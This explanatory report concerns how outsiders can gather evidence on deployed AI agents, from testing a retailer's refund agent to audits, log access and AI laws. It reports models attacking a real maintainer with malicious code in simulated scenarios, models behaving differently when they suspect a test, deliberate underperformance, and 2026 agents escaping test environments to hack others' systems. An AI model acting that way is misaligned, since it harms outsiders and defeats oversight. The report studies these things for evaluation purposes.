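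AISI's own researchers then tested how general the behaviour was. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with the cyber safeguards off. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Mythos 5.1, the direct successor to Mythos 5, did so in 0.3%. A finding about one version of a model may therefore be almost useless for predicting how the next will behave, even in the same scenarios.

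Some of that drop may not be real. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would in real use, making the measured rate too low. But if it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may behave worse because it sees no one to harm, making the rate too high. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so its 32% rate is especially hard to interpret. Conventional tests are also easy to recognise. In OpenAI's study, a detector classified at least 99% of runs in every group of these tests as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations.

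It also helps to know why a model did not misbehave. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5's score could easily rise in a system with fewer obstacles. Opus 5.5's result seems more likely to hold, though it is unclear whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

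Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident from just before the attack, and edited the agent's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25. In the same situations where it went on to attack, Mythos 5 often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. The work covers only hacking challenges, so none of these rates applies to refunds. Still, the retailer should watch what its agent does with a difficult case rather than rely on what it says when asked about the refund policy.

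### A checklist for the retailer's agent

The hypothetical refund study from earlier found that 40 of 100 attacks on test agents ended in a refund. The retailer can apply that finding to its own agent as follows:

1. Check what the rate counts. The 40% is a rate per attack, not per message, so the retailer needs to know how many attacks it receives. Suppose it guesses 20 a month. Its own message logs could improve the guess, and no published study can.
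2. Check the model and its version. If the vendor has replaced the model since the study, the 40% belongs to a different system, and the retailer should repeat a few of the attacks (with the permissions it needs) before using the number at all.
3. List the settings that differ, and work out the effect of those that allow it. One is the £50 limit, which the test agents lacked. An attacker who discovers it will ask for £49. The limit therefore caps the loss from each attack, but may not reduce the number that succeed.
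4. Allow for the differences that nobody can calculate, such as the retailer's own instructions and the real reviews its agent reads. The scaffold and data differ as well as the users, so a factor of 10 is more defensible than 3. Ten times 40% is impossible, so for high rates the factor should apply to the odds. Odds of 40 to 60 become a success rate of between 6% and 87%.
5. Turn the range into a cost. Twenty attacks a month would produce between 1 and 17 wrongful refunds, and a loss of roughly £60 to £870 if each is close to the limit.
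6. See whether the decision changes within that range. A limit of £20 would prevent 60% of the loss, or about £40 to £520 a month. If the extra staff time costs £30, the retailer should lower the limit now, however uncertain the estimate. If it costs £200, the right choice depends on where in the range the agent really falls, and a proper test of the agent is probably worth paying for.

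## Obtaining evidence on systems outsiders cannot test

The retailer can test its refund agent itself or pay someone to do it. Anyone else who wants to know about that agent, or about thousands like it, needs someone with access to share information, willingly or under legal pressure.

| Route | What it can show | Who controls it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the customer | How one agent behaves with its real settings | The customer, within its contracts | The results stay private |
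| Replicas of business software | How agents compare on realistic office tasks | The researchers who build the replica | Invented data and tidy settings |
| Commissioned audits | Whether a company's controls exist and work | The company that pays | The scope leaves out the riskiest systems |
| Government testers | What new models can do, and how well safeguards hold | The developer, if access is voluntary | Too little time, and few tests of business agents |
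| Researchers' access to logs | What happens in real use | Whoever holds the logs | Privacy protection hides rare events |
| Compulsory incident reports | Serious failures | Lawmakers set the threshold; companies detect the failures | Ordinary failures fall below the threshold |

### Testing one's own agent

A customer can run its agent in shadow mode, where the agent handles real cases but its decisions have no effect. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes such a run at a Vietnamese bank, whose agent checked new customers against sanctions lists. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list. Simulated tests then exposed the cause, a misconfigured rule that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Someone who tested only the underlying model would not have encountered that rule. Under Vietnamese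 law, the bank, not the vendor, was liable for the missed matches.

Tuan and Sanyal recommend first writing down what the agent may do, which subjects it may handle, which rules it must never break, and how much it may do alone. They then recommend at least two tests for each regulation, one where the agent should apply it correctly and one where it should catch a violation. For a numerical limit, they add tests just above and below it. The retailer could adapt this by asking for refunds of £49.99 and £50.01, and for two refunds of £45 on the same order.

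Tuan and Sanyal measured how well such tests cover the rules by generating 1,800 scenarios for finance, insurance and healthcare and comparing them with 125 real regulatory requirements. Scenarios built from a structured description of the industry and its rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, while those built around invented types of customer covered 33.1%. But the structured method's lead over simply prompting a model to write tests disappeared after a correction for multiple comparisons. The retailer can probably start by asking a model for test cases and add the awkward ones its staff remember. It shouldn't assume the list is complete, since even the best method missed about half of the requirements.

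Shadow mode cannot show the retailer how a shopper would respond to the agent, because she sees and answers only the employee's reply. Once the retailer has the permissions it needs, staff can explore such conversations by playing difficult customers in a copy of the system. They may still share the assumptions of the colleague who wrote the agent's instructions, so it is worth including at least one person who had no part in setting up the agent.

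A retailer that does all this has better evidence about its own agent than any published study could provide. But it has little reason to publish the results, and they would be of little use for judging another retailer's agent.

### Replicas of business software

Researchers who can't get access to a company can build an imitation of one. *WorkArena* (Drouin and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at ServiceNow and their collaborators, tests agents on filling in forms and searching lists in ServiceNow's actual software. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm in which language models play the agent's colleagues. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Salesforce's researchers, is the closest of the three to the retailer's case because it covers sales and customer service in a Salesforce account filled with invented records.

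In *CRMArena-Pro*, leading agents completed about 58% of single-exchange tasks, but only about 35% of those that needed a longer conversation. They also showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless instructed to consider it, and such instructions often made them worse at the task. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The weakness in longer conversations is still worth testing for, since a retailer that tries only single messages could miss it.

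Experts checked the tasks in *CRMArena-Pro*, so the tasks are less likely to be absurd. It would be more useful to know whether agents that do well on a replica also fail less in live accounts, but nobody seems to have published that comparison for any of the three. A vendor could make it by running the same tasks on copies of 50 customers' agents and comparing the scores with how often each customer's staff had to reverse a decision. OpenAI's study of public chats made a similar check for ChatGPT, but there is no equivalent for enterprise agents.

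Replicas have a selection bias too. Two of these three run on the platforms of companies whose researchers helped build the replicas, so their results are most informative about those platforms. Invented records also tend to be cleaner than a real shop's, which may list the same customer several times with different addresses.

### What an auditor can establish at each level

An auditor can see things that a customer can't, if the audited company allows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, based on how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion.

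| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | A question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; API access to versions of one system and a little private information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Do standard tests show that this system can help with a cyberattack? | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; some access to model internals, internal documents and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Did the company follow its own rules when it released this system? | Anything outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
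| AAL-3 | Years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Has the company hidden a major training run? | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Is the company keeping an agreement that it has strong reasons to break? | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

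In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 with investment, and were unsure about the other two levels.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use a different scale for a narrower job, testing what a model can do. Their Access Levels (ALs) describe what the evaluator gets:

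- **AL1** lets evaluators question the model, read its reasoning, switch off its filters and try a version without safety training. The developer tells them the model's hidden instructions and its tools. This is enough to find obvious weaknesses.
- **AL2** adds the ability to train the model further and to see the probability it gives each possible word. Evaluators can then look for abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out, and test the safeguards more precisely.
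- **AL3** opens the model's internal workings, full internal test reports and the design of the scaffold. It offers the best chance of finding a hidden trigger, or a model that deliberately does badly on tests.

The two scales are easy to confuse. An AL3 evaluation might take six weeks, whereas an AAL-3 audit takes years. Access to a model's raw word scores also falls in the lowest level of Brundage and colleagues' scale but in the middle level of Charnock and colleagues'. A reader who sees "level 1 access" in a report should check what the evaluators received.

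Charnock and colleagues include the scaffold's design only at AL3. This matters for judging agents because, at lower levels, evaluators may know which tools an agent has but not how its software assembles the text that the model reads. Results from AL1 and AL2 are therefore stronger evidence about models than about the products built around them.

Practice has lagged behind both schemes. Charnock and colleagues take 20 business days as the minimum, following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but outside evaluators had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less. They also found no case in which outsiders had tried AL3's deep access to internals on a closed model. Companies worry that evaluators could leak secrets or work out a model's design from its word probabilities, and that supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that controlled interfaces and confidentiality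 agreements already deal with similar risks in other industries. This answer is fairly convincing for AL2, since developers had already granted most of its elements separately, but less so for AL3, which has no known precedent.

Even a thorough audit may not cover the retailer's agent. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI company maintains many versions of its models, some made for particular customers, so an audit of the flagship product can miss a riskier one. The audited product also changes when someone enables a tool, relaxes a filter or sends requests to a different model. They suggest that each audit list the conditions its conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. This would help the retailer, because its vendor can replace the model without asking.

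It wouldn't make sense for the retailer to commission such an audit, because even the cheapest would cost about as much as 20 years of wrongful refunds at the worst estimated loss of £870 a month. The vendor could buy one audit for all its customers, but it would then choose the auditor and the scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and, at AAL-3, to be paid by someone other than the audited company. They also expect companies to fix problems before an audit is published. This helps customers, but it makes published audits a poor source for estimating how common the problems were.

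### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The fullest recent test of inside access concerns an internal deployment. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, was getting access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic could not veto METR's publications but could require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model design. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

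Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own AI research. The evaluators saw data on each stage of training, the computing power it used, the test scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, included about fifteen interviews, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

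METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

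The unreleased models changed the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included. Public data left out recent models, which in this case made progress look slower than it was.

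Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since rivals would value details of how a company doubled its rate of progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

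The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In the private version, Anthropic also said the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

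METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about risk. These reviews are some evidence that METR didn't go easy on Anthropic, even though evaluators who depend on a company for access might be tempted to.

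The assessment covers the pace of research, so it provides very little evidence of how often Anthropic's internal agents misbehave. METR's work on the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents is more relevant to that question. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeating this assessment would require Anthropic to admit a second team, and it is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

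Companies that invite evaluators are unlikely to be typical. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. The list doesn't include Salesforce, HubSpot, ServiceNow or any Chinese developer.

### Opening the logs to researchers

Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to records of real use, modelled on the disclosure of trades in financial markets. For high-risk applications, a company would provide three kinds of data through a secure interface: logs of events, traces of the steps a system took, and descriptions of the model, including its version and known limitations. Researchers could then see, for instance, whether a type of error became more common after the model changed. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand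 whatever they needed.

The obvious objection is privacy. Strauss and colleagues would protect the event logs with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that they reveal almost nothing about any single record. If *D* and *D′* are two sets of records that differ by one record, a method *M* must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set of possible results *S*. A smaller ε gives more protection and needs more noise. For a simple count, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 2.8 when ε is 0.5. If a platform had 3,000 wrongful refunds last month, that noise hardly matters. If one shop had three, the published figure could easily be zero or six. Protected logs could therefore show how common a failure is across a platform, but not which customers have a problem.

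Researchers also can't count a failure until someone has recognised it. A wrongful refund looks like any other refund in the log, so a researcher would probably have to read the conversation to notice it. Adding noise protects privacy much better in counts than in text, such as a message where a shopper describes her divorce and gives her new address. Letting researchers read copies of conversations in a supervised room, without taking any away, therefore seems more realistic than sending them a data stream.

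Trade secrets are harder to protect in traces than in counts. A trace can reveal an agent's instructions, its tools and the order in which it uses them, which together make up much of what the vendor sells. It would also reveal the retailer's sales and complaints. Confidentiality agreements and small samples reduce this risk, but the vendor and the retailer would still both have to consent.

Strauss and colleagues note that fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from sharing detailed logs, which can reveal bias or leaks of private data. They propose legal protection for companies that share data and researchers who study it, and compare this with the rules for American banks, which must report suspicious transactions and are protected from lawsuits when they do so in good faith. But those reports go to a government agency, and banks are forbidden to disclose that they exist, so the comparison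 supports reporting to a regulator better than it supports access by academics. Any protection should be narrow. Sharing a log shouldn't in itself expose a retailer to a claim, but a shopper whose address an AI agent leaked should still be able to bring one.

Strauss and colleagues think companies could open this access with minimal effort, because monitoring tools already record traces in similar formats. That may be true of the software, but deciding who counts as a verified academic and getting consent from thousands of business customers would take far more work. A refund agent also might not count as high-risk, and a model provider's logs would omit customers who forbid it to keep their data.

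### Official powers and compulsory reports

Governments can test systems by agreement with developers or by law, and so far most testing has been by agreement. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Few outsiders get this much access. But a developer that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it, and the institutes use their limited time mainly on the most capable models.

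The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

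These powers apply to the company that provides the model. If the retailer's agent runs on Claude through Salesforce, the Commission can investigate Anthropic, but the retailer doesn't become a model provider by writing instructions for the agent. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's AI Office can also supervise systems built by the same company as the model, which would include OpenAI's own agents. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and not to ordinary refund agents.

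Whether the Act covers a developer's own testing is in dispute. It exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such tests beyond the law's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Arguably, though, a test stops being laboratory work once it reaches somebody else's server. The developers could answer that the Act's definition of real-world testing implies a deliberate trial, and these were accidents. The Commission may soon have to take a position, since Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies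 as soon as that month.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on each new frontier model. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also summarize for the office the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. This is one of the few legal duties aimed directly at internal deployment. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

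The retailer will learn little from either law. California's definition of an incident covers events such as deaths after a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An agent that leaks addresses or pays false refunds falls far below that threshold. The incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests, and the public gets an anonymised annual summary. The laws could improve a government's understanding of the most serious risks without adding to what researchers know about ordinary business agents.

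### Who agrees to be studied

Evidence from voluntary testing depends on who agrees to take part. Suppose a platform has 1,000 customers that use AI agents to handle refunds. At 200 of them, staff check the refunds and 2% of attacks succeed. At the other 800, nobody checks and 10% succeed, so the average across all customers is 8.4%. When a researcher asks for volunteers, 30% of the customers that check refunds agree, but only 5% of the others do. She tests 60 customers that check and 40 that don't, and finds an average of 5.2%, which is lower than the platform's average because customers that check were more likely to volunteer.

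She can correct this if the vendor discloses one figure, the share of its customers who use an approval queue. Weighting each group's failure rate by its true share gives the correct overall rate, 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. The figure contains no personal data and gives attackers little help. Vendors could publish a dozen figures like this with almost no effort, on topics such as permissions, access to email and unattended runs. These would probably do more to make outside research usable than another benchmark would.

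The correction works only if volunteers without an approval queue resemble other customers without one. They may not, since a shop that welcomes a researcher may also be more careful about permissions. The vendor would do better to draw 100 customers at random, offer each a free test and report how many refused. If 40 refuse, they are the unseen share in the limits worked out earlier, and a reader can see how much the result depends on them.

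The bias could also make the average system look worse than it is. A company may call in auditors because it has just had a scare, and government institutes choose models that they expect to be dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that public buyers should require audits and that governments should clarify how insurance covers AI risks. Such requirements could change who gets studied. If an insurer required a basic test for cover, it would receive results from shops that would never have volunteered, including those that had never checked their agent's permissions. The insurer would learn nothing about uninsured shops, and others could learn from the results only if the insurer shared them.
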